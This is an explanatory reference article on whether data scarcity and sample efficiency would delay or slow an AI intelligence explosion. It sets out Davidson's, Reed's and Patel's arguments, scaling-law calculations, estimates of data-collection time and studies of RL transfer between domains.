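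In-context learning, where a model learns within a session, already needs few examples, but the model works from a list of words. Davidson expects that learning a whole job this way will require "neuralese", internal representations that the model builds up and reuses without putting them into words. An AI accountant could then form its own concept of how a client's books tend to go wrong and apply it the following month. He thinks this will probably work, though it may take changes to the network's design as large as the Transformer.

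Synthetic data could improve sample efficiency, which Davidson measures by how much real-world data an AI needs to learn a job. An AI that can turn one recording of an accountant into a hundred useful practice cases needs fewer recordings. Davidson cites "dreaming", in which a system practises on imagined experience, and EfficientZero, which plans its moves in games using a learned model of the game. More speculatively, AI systems could build detailed simulations of whole workflows. The sceptics in Transformer's account see this as circular, because a model that does not yet understand a messy workplace cannot produce data that captures it. Their objection is stronger against simulations built from scratch than against variations on real recordings.

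**New paradigms.** If deep learning itself limits sample efficiency, companies could use their automated researchers to search for a different approach along many lines of research in parallel. Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at this.

Davidson expects some combination of these to work, because all four look tractable to him and the incentives would be strong. This is a judgement about future research, and he reports no trend that reaches the human level on a particular date. Four routes make the conclusion more likely than any one would, but they are not independent, because all would fail if automated researchers were good at routine engineering and bad at finding new ideas.

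### Why a learning algorithm might transfer when a network does not

In a fast explosion, researchers would develop these methods on digital tasks, many of them simulated. Davidson argues that the procedure used to train a network usually works well in other fields even when the network itself does badly there, at least if the procedure doesn't look specialised to the field it came from. Davidson is responding to a reasonable doubt about whether the methods would work in a hospital or a factory, given that today's models often do badly on tasks unlike those in their training.

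He supports this with three main examples of varying strength. AlphaZero's success at both chess and Go is real transfer, but between similar games. Both have exact rules and allow unlimited practice in simulation, so AlphaZero is weak evidence of how well an algorithm would do without a simulator.

The Transformer has spread to fields that differ more from one another. Researchers developed it for text, and it later proved useful for images, audio and robot control. However, it did not make it possible to learn those subjects from little data. A Transformer needs a great many images to learn to label them, for example. So the example shows that a learning method can work in a new field, but Davidson's argument also requires that a method which is *sample-efficient* in one field will be sample-efficient in another. A method might learn mathematics from few examples by exploiting something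 particular to mathematics, such as the ability to check each line of a proof.

Human learning is the best example of his claim. It evolved for hunting on the savanna, yet people now use it to learn string theory, surgery and tax law from small amounts of data. Davidson calls this very striking, and it is hard to explain if efficient learning must always be fitted to one field.

There are still two reasons for caution. The first is that people invented string theory and tax law, so it is not surprising that people can learn them. This matters little for Davidson's purpose, since he wants AI to take over jobs that people already do. The second comes from the earlier debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky suggested that a baby is a good design that receives a lot of raw data. Hanson replied that babies inherit a great deal of content about what to pay attention to, and that adults then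 teach them explicitly. If Hanson is right, people need few examples partly because they start with knowledge of the physical and social world. An algorithm developed on software tasks might lack that knowledge, though it could acquire some of it from pre-training on human text and video.

The distinction between a network and a learning algorithm is also least clear for the route Davidson thinks is likely to work, which is learning within a session. The weights don't change during a session, so the trained network is itself the learner. It acquired its ability to learn new tasks in training, and Davidson's own premise is that what a network acquires in training transfers badly. He acknowledges in a footnote to the Forethought essay that this is "a bit of an in-between case". He imagines that the weights hold a general method of learning, while the network's temporary activity holds what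 it has learned about the job. His three examples can't show whether training on digital tasks would produce such a general method or one that works only on tasks resembling the training set.

### Choosing the algorithm without the real world

Davidson proposes a procedure that would meet Reed's objection that an isolated laboratory has no real problems on which to compare learning algorithms. Researchers would develop a learning method on some digital tasks, test it on very different digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and repeat until they found a method that transferred well. For example, they might develop it on coding and mathematics problems, then see how quickly it learned general computer use, the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a government department's convoluted IT systems.

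He thinks success across such large gaps would be strong evidence that the method could also transfer to real-world work. He also points out that AI companies would have advantages that evolution lacked. Human learning did not evolve to work outside its original setting, whereas a company can aim for transfer, measure it and try again. It can also design virtual tasks to resemble real ones, using information from the internet, paid experts and firms that already use its systems.

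This answers Reed's challenge as he put it, since the laboratory would have a varied set of problems and a way to compare algorithms. There is still some doubt about how widely the result would apply. The proposed tests cover very different subjects, but all the digital ones run on a computer, where an AI can try again at once and usually see what its action did. A nurse, by contrast, has to notice what a patient isn't saying, and a sales manager may wait months to find out whether a new approach worked. A method that relies on fast feedback could pass every digital test and still learn slowly in jobs like these. The few real-world tasks in Davidson's procedure are therefore its most informative part, but they also take the longest to repeat.

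If researchers keep adjusting the method until it passes the tests of transfer, they are optimising for those tests, and good scores stop being evidence of transfer to anything else. This is Reed's Goodhart problem applied to the learning method itself. Researchers could reduce it by reserving some fields for a single final test, but that test would settle the dispute with Reed only if it included work with slow or ambiguous feedback.

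### Two slowdowns that Davidson grants

Davidson looked for ways in which data could hold back the explosion itself, and he found two that he takes seriously.

The first concerns data quality. Developers can now improve their data by collecting what skilled people already know, for instance by having models rebuild software that human engineers once wrote. Davidson calls the best data they can easily get this way the "human-quality ceiling". Above that ceiling, developers have no human examples left to collect, so AI has to create better examples than any it has seen. It might think for a long time about a problem, write down the improved solution and train its successor to produce that solution directly. The long thinking uses scarce computing power that copying an expert does not need.

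He doesn't think progress would stop at the ceiling, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Human experts already build practice tasks that they can mark but could not do themselves. He does think progress would become harder. Like Reed, he thinks much of the measured improvement in algorithms may have come from better data. If so, forecasts that project this improvement into the explosion, including Davidson's own, have been too aggressive. But data in many areas has already been approaching the ceiling, and if software progress has not slowed there, which he finds plausible, the effect is probably small.

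The second slowdown, which he calls the "paradigm tax", comes from a lack of training data about new ideas. Today's models understand the Transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. Even the inventor of an idea may not understand it deeply, and Davidson notes that physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. An AI could therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on the techniques it invents. New programming languages and new ways of organising research would cause the same problem.

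Davidson thinks that adding an AI's paper about its discovery to the next model's training data would help much less than one might expect. A learner with poor sample efficiency does not master a concept from a handful of papers. It needs a broad set of examples of the technique in use. AI would have to spend resources generating these, and training on synthetic data alone often works less well than including some human data. Companies would either spend those resources or avoid promising techniques that require them, and either choice would slow them down.

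A reader commenting on the newsletter edition of the Forethought essay turns this concession into an objection, suspecting that a real explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, has to keep up with a changing field, and learning it from a few recent results requires sample efficiency. If that is right, Davidson has the order wrong, because the explosion would depend on the efficient learner he expects it to produce.

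Davidson partly anticipates this in a footnote. When AI first matches human researchers, he says, people will still do the parts of the work for which there is little data. Without them, AI would get by through constant checking, testing and very long thinking, which would slow it seriously but not cancel its advantages elsewhere. This explains how AI could reach parity without good taste. It explains less well how progress could keep accelerating for long afterwards, since human researchers would have less to contribute as the field moved beyond what they knew. The same reader agrees with Davidson that learning algorithms generalise further than trained models, but might give more weight to how hard it is to gather data in each field and integrate AI into it.

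### When a handicap slows progress without stopping acceleration

Davidson concludes that both problems would lengthen the explosion but would not stop it from accelerating. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a data problem makes everything take 50% longer, the first step takes six months and the second takes one and a half, so the second is still four times as fast.

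Suppose four successive improvements would take eight, four, two and one months without a shortage of data, and the shortage multiplies each of these times by a number called the handicap. This longer series shows how much depends on the handicap staying constant.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 1.5 at every step | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
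| Starts at 1.5 and grows by half each step | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 32.8 |
| Starts at 1.5 and doubles each step | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Starts at 1.5 and triples each step | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 97.5 |

With a constant handicap, each step still takes half as long as the one before. If the handicap grows by half at each step, each step takes three quarters as long as the one before, so progress still accelerates, but less. If the handicap doubles, every step takes the same time, and if it grows any faster, progress slows down. In general, if each step would take a fraction *q* of the previous step's time with a constant handicap, and the handicap grows by a factor *g* per step, each step takes *q* × *g* times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *q* × *g* is less than one.

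Davidson gives a reason to expect a constant handicap. Once AI is above the human-quality ceiling, every later step equally lacks a stock of better human data to draw on. Similarly, every new paradigm arrives without a literature. But he expects the paradigm tax to end eventually, once AI learns well enough to master a new technique from a short description. AI might then cope with new paradigms better than people do, since thousands of copies could read everything about a technique and practise it at the same time.

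But the same missing resource can be harder to do without at one step than at another. Just above human level, experts can check much of what an AI produces. Several steps later they may not understand it, and each generation of synthetic data would rest on earlier synthetic data that no person had verified. That would increase the handicap, but better AI would also be better at constructing and checking data, which would reduce it. Davidson gives no measurements showing which effect is larger, so a constant handicap is a reasonable simplification, but nobody has established how accurate it is.

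Davidson also considers whether the ceiling could make progress accelerate *more* than expected. Suppose data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. This extra difficulty would already have slowed recent progress a little more each year, and forecasts based on that progress would assume the trend continues. Past the ceiling, the extra difficulty would stop increasing, so AI would improve faster than forecast. He thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely, because creating new knowledge differs from collecting what people already know.

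None of this shows that progress would accelerate. The unhandicapped series in the table gets faster because the assumption behind it is that each improvement makes the next one quicker. Davidson's reasoning is conditional in the same way. Someone who already expects an accelerating explosion should still expect one after taking data into account, but nothing here answers doubts based on computing power.

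### How much delay he expects

Davidson is least confident about the period before the explosion. He says data might "significantly delay" the automation of AI research, depending on how well RL generalises as companies scale it up. If it generalises badly, the delay also depends on how hard it is to gather specialised data for the many parts of AI research. Companies might have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most of the work.

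He expects fairly minor slowdowns during the explosion itself and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. He guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. This depends on companies getting access to the data, and he expects them to overcome firms' reluctance to share it. His guess does not cover industries with little competition, and he says legal barriers could add real delay where regulation is heavy.

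These estimates allow for more time than the phrase "intelligence explosion" may suggest. In one passage, Davidson supposes the explosion would compress many years of AI progress into one. If the need for data doubled that to two years, and learning most competitive work took another year, AI would have learned that work about three years after it first matched human researchers. Davidson gives no upper limit for the additional delay before AI matches them.

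## How much data a job takes and how long it would take to collect

Davidson's third step needs an AI that can learn a job from about as much data as a person uses. Today's models use far more, though how much more depends heavily on what counts as data.

### How much more data models use than people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to about 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times the person's total at 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 times at 100 trillion, and a million times at 200 trillion, so his phrase "close to a million fold" applies to the top of his range.

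Studies have found that children hear about 100,000 to a million words a month. From these, the psychologist Frank (2023) estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that by the age of 20 a person has met between 30 million words and, for a keen reader, 400 million. The models he looked at had trained on roughly a trillion tokens, and he put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude. For models trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens, his range for people gives a ratio of 25,000 to about three million.

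Patel rejects the objection that evolution had already trained the human brain before birth, because the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts the genome at three gigabytes, against terabytes for a leading model. It is actually smaller than that, since three billion letters of DNA at two bits each take up about 750 megabytes. He thinks evolution supplied something closer to the settings and goals of the learning process. A participant in the online discussion *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on* likewise compares evolution to a search over brain designs. But a small amount of inherited information can still be very useful. Frank lists inborn expectations about objects and other people as one possible reason why children learn so fast, and these might fit easily into a genome.

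Another objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel accepts that this would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 10 to 100 billion, the ratio for the same models falls to between 100 and 10,000. One participant in the same online discussion calculated that a human gets about 30 times more data than the model, but says this counts everything that reaches the brain, whether or not the brain learns from it.

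Patel answers that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent in general. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. He estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, but says deafblind people are basically as capable as anyone else except where the missing senses matter directly. This is good evidence that the volume of sensory data does not explain general intelligence, but weaker evidence about jobs such as plumbing, where the senses are part of the skill.

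The post that Byrnes was commenting on argues that most of the gap comes from unfairly comparing an educated person with a network that starts from nothing. An adult learning a new job builds on two decades of earlier learning, so the fair comparison is with a pre-trained model. Patel replies that even pre-trained models need far more examples for each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. The ratio of examples a model needs to those a person needs for each additional job matters more for data collection time than the lifetime ratio, but Patel gives no measurement of it.

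### Why a bigger model would not close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token, so size might explain why humans need less data. Patel estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and that leading models have about five trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, models would have to be about 20 times larger to match the brain in size.

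He rejects this explanation using a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, often called the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they trained. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data, and A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Enlarging the model can shrink the first of these terms toward zero but doesn't change the second.

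The most that size could save follows in four steps:

1. The computing power that training takes is roughly proportional to N × D. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives by setting the slope of the loss to zero, a fixed budget gives the lowest loss when a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. A model that meets this condition is "compute-optimal".
2. In such a model, the size penalty is b/a times the data penalty, so the two together equal (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
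3. If N grows without limit, the size penalty disappears. The data penalty can then rise to that whole total without making the loss any worse.
4. The new, smaller amount of data D′ therefore satisfies B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Solving this gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, an infinitely large model needs about 8.5 times less data, which Patel gives as "~10". The published constants were flawed, however. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and got a noticeably different fit. The original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Two other groups have also fitted the same formula, one in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and the other, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*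 (2026).

| Fit | a | b | Largest saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

The first three fits all use data from the 2022 paper, so they are not independent, but the fourth uses new experiments and gives a similar result. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, an infinitely large model would match Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion tokens, still more than 900 times what Patel's eighteen-year-old has taken in. Enlarging a compute-optimal model 20-fold, to the size of the brain by Patel's count, would cut the data needed for the same loss by a factor of only about four.

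The saving is larger if the model starts out too small. Small models are cheaper to run, so laboratories have a reason to train them on extra data. For a model with a tenth of the compute-optimal number of parameters for its data, the four fits give a maximum saving of about 24 to 40 times, which is still far less than 50,000 times.

An infinite model is also far outside the range of any experiment. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the difference in computing power grew. The formula describes how well a model predicts text, and two models with the same loss might still need different numbers of examples to learn accounting.

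Patel's result limits what developers can gain by enlarging a model and otherwise training it as before, showing it each token once. Developers can also show a model the same text several times. Qin and colleagues tested this on models of up to 600 million parameters and found that the benefit levels off. By their fitted constants, if their largest model began with 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition would help it roughly as much as having five times as much data. They found that this maximum benefit falls as models grow, so a developer can't simply multiply the gains from size and repetition.

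A better training recipe could save more data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares three recipes and finds that loss falls at a similar rate in all of them as data increases, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. Its preliminary analysis suggests that a recipe with a smaller data penalty keeps the same proportional advantage however much data there is. At those exponents, halving the penalty would cut the data needed by a factor of 18 to 20. Patel concludes that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether", and Davidson expects automated researchers to look for such a curve. The calculation therefore doesn't refute Davidson, but it means his argument has to rely on new methods rather than larger versions of today's models.

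*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the plausible ways to close the gap would take more computing power than leading systems use now. Computing power would be the scarce resource in a software intelligence explosion.

### What a thousand recorded workers would provide

In the Forethought essay, Davidson imagines that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. This gives about 330 person-years of experience per job (1,000 × 4/12), which he rounds down to 300. He assumes that everyone cooperates and that by then AI learns at least as efficiently as a person.

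If a person takes two years to learn the job, the 330 person-years of recordings would be enough for an AI that needs up to about 165 times as much data as a person. In general, the recording time in years is the number of years a person takes to learn the job, multiplied by how many times as much data the AI needs, divided by the number of people recording. The table applies this formula to a job that takes two years to learn.

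| Data the AI needs, relative to a person | 100 recorders | 1,000 recorders | 10,000 recorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 weeks | 1 week | under a day |
| 165 times | 3.3 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 1,000 times | 20 years | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 10,000 times | 200 years | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50,000 times | 1,000 years | 100 years | 10 years |

The bottom row assumes that the low end of Patel's lifetime ratio also applies to a single job. For 1,000 recorders to collect enough data in four months, researchers would then have to make learning about 300 times more efficient. At the top of his range, a million times, they would have to make it about 6,000 times more efficient. A pre-trained model may need much less improvement than either figure suggests, because it already knows a lot about most jobs.

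Patel, however, suggests that each skill could take a lot of extra data. He compares a model's training to a person who needs a couple of decades of courses, with hundreds of professors teaching at once, to learn to polish a Word file. The comparison isn't a measurement, but 20 years with 200 professors would be 4,000 person-years, or 12 times Davidson's recordings, for one small part of an office job.

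Recording more people helps only in jobs that many people do. Suppose a specialism has 50 practitioners and takes ten years to learn. Recording all of them for four months yields about 17 person-years of data, which is enough only if the AI needs no more than 1.7 times as much data as a person. If it needs 165 times as much, the recording takes 33 years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for several leading AI companies, already has this problem. He told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Red teamers are experts who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Davidson accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who has them.

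Recording a thousand people for four months also misses some of what one person would see over a much longer career. If a buyer chooses a supplier that proves unreliable 18 months later, no recording contains both the choice and the result. Recording more people doesn't fix this, though old company records may fill some of the gaps. The very short times in the table are therefore too optimistic for any job with a yearly cycle or slow consequences.

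An AI that learns only from recordings of accountants at work might need more hours than a human trainee, even if its learning algorithm is just as good. The trainee can ask questions and have someone correct her mistakes, whereas the recordings only show what her colleagues did. Frank lists similar help among the possible reasons why children learn efficiently: they take part in conversations, and adults often simplify their language for them.

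### Building practice tasks by hand

The alternative is to build RL environments, each of which takes one engineer-week, according to a figure Reed takes from Mechanize. The number needed for a whole economy depends on how finely its work is divided. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026), a George Washington University working paper, divides the 18,796 tasks in O*NET, a database of American occupations, into 23,850 task-activity pairs across 923 occupations. For example, it splits "diagnose and repair heating systems" into diagnosis, which is mostly reasoning, and repair, which is mostly manual work.

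One environment for each pair would take 23,850 engineer-weeks, or about 460 engineer-years. A thousand engineers could finish in under six months. But a Mechanize environment addresses one failure of one model, and a model can surely get more than one thing wrong when diagnosing heating systems. At 100 environments per pair, the work would take 46,000 engineer-years, or 46 years for the same thousand engineers.

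The catalogue is only a rough guide. Some activities recur in many occupations and could share environments, which would reduce the total. Others are physical, and a software environment cannot fully reproduce them. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga used language models to classify the pairs, and they estimate that about 40% of American working time, weighted by economic importance, goes on tasks that are purely digital, within current AI's reasoning ability and free of professional or legal barriers. So even a complete set of software environments would leave out much of the economy.

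Recording 1,000 people in each of the 923 occupations would take about 308,000 person-years, far more than the engineers' 46,000. But the people recorded would be doing their usual jobs anyway, while the engineers would have to build environments full time. The engineers' total could fall sharply if AI wrote the environments, as Davidson expects. But McIntyre says building environments depends heavily on human expertise, and that anyone who goes too fast will "just produce slop".

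### Collecting data in rounds

These estimates all assume that developers know in advance what data to collect, which Reed doubts. He asked Transformer to suppose that every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of this data before they could begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would then need more time to learn how to use the data. He thinks delays like these would stretch takeoff by several years.

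Extra recorders can't remove this delay. Developers must train a system and try it out before they know what the first recordings missed, so the second round cannot start until the first has finished. A simple sum, which is this reference's own illustration and comes from neither side, separates the parts:

total time = access delay + recording time + (number of rounds × length of each round)

The access delay is the time needed to persuade firms and workers to share their data. The recording time is the figure from the table above. Each round means training a system, trying it on the job and collecting whatever data was missing. The durations below are invented to roughly match the two views.

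| Assumptions | Access delay | Recording time | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid view | 2 months | 4 months | 2 of 2 months | 10 months |
| Rapid view, but with slow rounds | 2 months | 4 months | 6 of 8 months | 4.5 years |
| Gradual view, but with quick rounds | 12 months | 6 months | 2 of 2 months | 22 months |
| Gradual view | 12 months | 6 months | 6 of 8 months | 5.5 years |

With these numbers, the rounds account for most of the difference. Using slow rounds in the rapid view adds more than three and a half years, while using the longer access delay and recording time adds only one year. Access would matter most in an industry whose firms refused to share anything for years, and recording time would matter most if AI still needed thousands of times more data than a person.

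A more efficient learner would probably need fewer rounds, because it could fill small gaps from a few examples or from its own mistakes. Different fields can also go through their rounds at the same time. If what Reed's developers learned about using factory recordings also applied to hospital recordings, later fields would need fewer rounds than the first. Reed and Davidson would probably disagree about how much of that knowledge carries over.

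The length of a round depends less on the AI than on how long it takes to check the work. Bookkeeping can be checked the same day by seeing whether the accounts balance, and six rounds might take a few weeks. A new step in chip manufacturing can't be judged until the factory has made and tested the chips, however quickly the AI learns from the result.

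## Tests of how efficiently models learn and how far their skills transfer

Later fields will need fewer rounds of data collection if practice in one field improves a model's work in others, and each round will need fewer recordings if models can learn from less data. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on small open models, and other studies compare how well AI does in different kinds of work. All of these studies measure today's learning algorithms, while Davidson relies on one that nobody has found yet. A poor result therefore shows how much better than today's that algorithm must be, but doesn't refute Davidson.

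### Training on maths alone

Most transfer experiments train on mathematics, because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, only on maths problems, then tested it on other subjects. Its score rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Across four tests of reasoning outside maths, the scores in the paper average 30.2% before training and 51.0% after. The paper prints a higher final average, which doesn't match the four scores.

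A copy trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions did almost as well in maths and science, but its programming score fell to 21.9% and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that RL on maths preserved other skills better than imitation did, though it reported only limited gains outside maths. A model that learns one job by imitating expert trajectories may therefore get worse at others unless developers keep training it on those too.

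In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on the same base model, using 48,000 problems from Huan's collection. They also trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, on these problems. The table gives the scores before and after RL on maths.

| Test | Huan and colleagues: Qwen | Cheng and colleagues: Qwen | Cheng and colleagues: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
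| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Detecting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

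In both studies, maths training helped Qwen with science, programming and planning, but the gains in science and programming were much smaller in the second. Their results on instructions and false statements differ. Gemma trained on the same problems as Qwen, but its results often moved in the opposite direction. For example, maths training made Qwen worse at using tools and Gemma better.

Some of the apparent transfer probably isn't transfer. Before any training, the same Qwen model scored 10.7% on the planning test in one study and 54.3% in the other, so the difference must come from how the researchers posed the questions or marked the answers. An untrained model may give the right answer in a form that the marking program rejects, and practice in any subject could teach it the accepted form. Without the planning test, Huan's average gain outside maths falls from 21 points to about 10.

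*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with their versions from before RL. After RL, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.2 points in other fields. Models trained on maths, code or both gained nothing, on average, on a group of tests that included legal, medical and financial questions. But a few extreme cases have a large effect on these averages. Three models lost more than 23 points outside their own fields, and one gained 24. Eight of the 18 also got worse in the fields they had trained on, so they may have learned little that could transfer.

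Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one copy of a small model on maths problems, one on code problems, and one on problems from subjects that require a lot of factual knowledge, using 40,000 problems for each. No copy improved significantly overall outside its own area. Maths training helped with code but lowered scores on the knowledge tests. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at maths and got worse at knowledge questions, perhaps because fields such as medicine and finance have less in common with each other than two branches of maths do.

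### Which fields benefit from training elsewhere

*Breaking Barriers* suggests that transfer depends on whether two fields use similar reasoning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) attributes transfer to how much a model has already learned about a field in pre-training. In its experiments, maths, code and science benefited from RL in other fields, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with their own data. The first three subjects are common in pre-training text, so RL in other fields helped the model use what it had already learned about them. The other three are rarer. If this explanation is right, the fields with the fewest records also gain the least from training in other fields, as the gradual view predicts. Even in maths and code, results on the harder tests improved much less without training in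 the subject itself.

Training a model in one field can do little for its skill in another. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a minimum accuracy that a trained model should reach on new problems. The base model was right only 4% of the time when it had to translate questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. After training on SQL, the calculated minimum was 56%, but after training in any one of the other three fields, it was below 13%. SQL was the extreme case, and training improved on the base model in nine of the study's 12 pairings of one training field with a different test field.

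The studies also disagree about which fields help each other. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training improved performance on puzzles but often reduced it in programming, and that training a base model on code lowered its scores on most other tasks. Huan and Hu both found that maths training improved programming. Until researchers can predict which training will help, a company that wants a model to do a new job has to test it on that job.

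In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of two Qwen models, with four and eight billion parameters, on more varied skills: maths, science, coding, following instructions and using workplace software. Maths training raised science scores by about five points, almost as much as training on science did. To see how closely the skills were related, they also compared how training had changed each copy's weights. The changes for maths, science and coding pointed in similar directions, while those for instructions and workplace software had almost nothing in common with the rest.

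They then trained one model, in two sizes, on all five fields together. The larger version beat the copy trained only on maths by about seven points on two maths competitions, because training on related fields also helped. Where a field had no related fields, progress depended on its share of the training mixture. Both sizes scored well below the specialist copies on one test of following complicated instructions. Of the five fields, following instructions and using workplace software are the closest to ordinary office work, and they got the least help from the others.

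Outside researchers can do only a few experiments on office work. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trains AI agents in one environment at a time and tests them in the rest, because few such environments are public. AI companies have many more environments, so they probably know more about transfer between office tasks than anyone else.

The same experiments give some support to Davidson's distinction between trained models and learning algorithms. Wu and colleagues used essentially the same algorithm in all five fields, and it improved the specialist copies in every one, by 3 to 19 points on the smaller model and 5 to 25 on the larger one. So the algorithm transferred even where the trained networks didn't. Like the Transformer, it was general but not sample-efficient, since it needed about 10,000 to 50,000 practice problems in each field. It also needed a way to score the answers.

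### New abilities or better use of old ones

Transfer also depends on whether RL teaches a model new ways of solving problems or only makes it use its existing ways more reliably. If it only does the latter, a model that lacks a field's methods will still need human examples of them before RL, as Patel argues.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether RL increases the number of problems models can solve by giving them 1,024 attempts at each one. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, RL on maths doubled Qwen's chance of solving a problem at the first attempt, from 16% to 33%. But the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. Wu and colleagues found that their combined models were no better than the untrained ones on AIME after 32 attempts each. In these cases, RL made the models more reliable without increasing the number of problems they could solve.

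The result was different on BoxNet, a task that Qwen rarely managed before training. Maths training raised its success rate on the first attempt from 4% to 10%, and the share of problems it solved at least once from 34% to 51%. A model may therefore use rarely used abilities much more often after training on something else.

Cheng and colleagues explain both results with a mathematical model in which an AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL changes how often the AI picks each strategy. For a new problem that resembles one training problem, the rule is:

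new weight of a strategy = old probability × (factor by which training changed its probability)^c

Here c measures how similar the AI considers the two problems. Dividing the new weights by their total turns them back into probabilities.

Suppose an AI is equally likely to try algebra or trial and error on a new problem. Training has raised its chance of trying algebra on a related problem from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8 for algebra and 0.2 for trial and error. If c is 0.5, the weights on the new problem become about 0.67 and 0.22, so the AI now tries algebra there 75% of the time. This helps if the new problem needs algebra but hurts if it needs trial and error, so the same training can improve performance in one field and worsen it in another.

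The rule multiplies existing probabilities, so a strategy with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. In practice the limit is less clear. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from the trained model with 16 from the untrained one on each of 240 questions. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the untrained model's answers to the same question. The model may have learned those strategies through RL, but 16 answers are too few to be sure. A strategy that the untrained model used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 72% of the time.

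### Whether models need less data than before

Recent experiments show that sample efficiency can improve somewhat, but they compare training recipes and don't measure how sample efficiency has changed over the years.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* considers a laboratory with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. It tests larger models, regularisation (which discourages a model from memorising its training data), combining several models, and training one model to imitate another. These techniques are familiar from the years when researchers had only small collections of text or images, yet earlier work on the same problem hadn't tuned regularisation at all. The success of these simple methods suggests that laboratories have overlooked easy gains, probably because text was plentiful and computing power was the main constraint. This supports the fast-takeoff view, since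 slow progress while few people were trying is weak evidence of what a determined search would find. But these methods save data by using more computing power, which is scarce.

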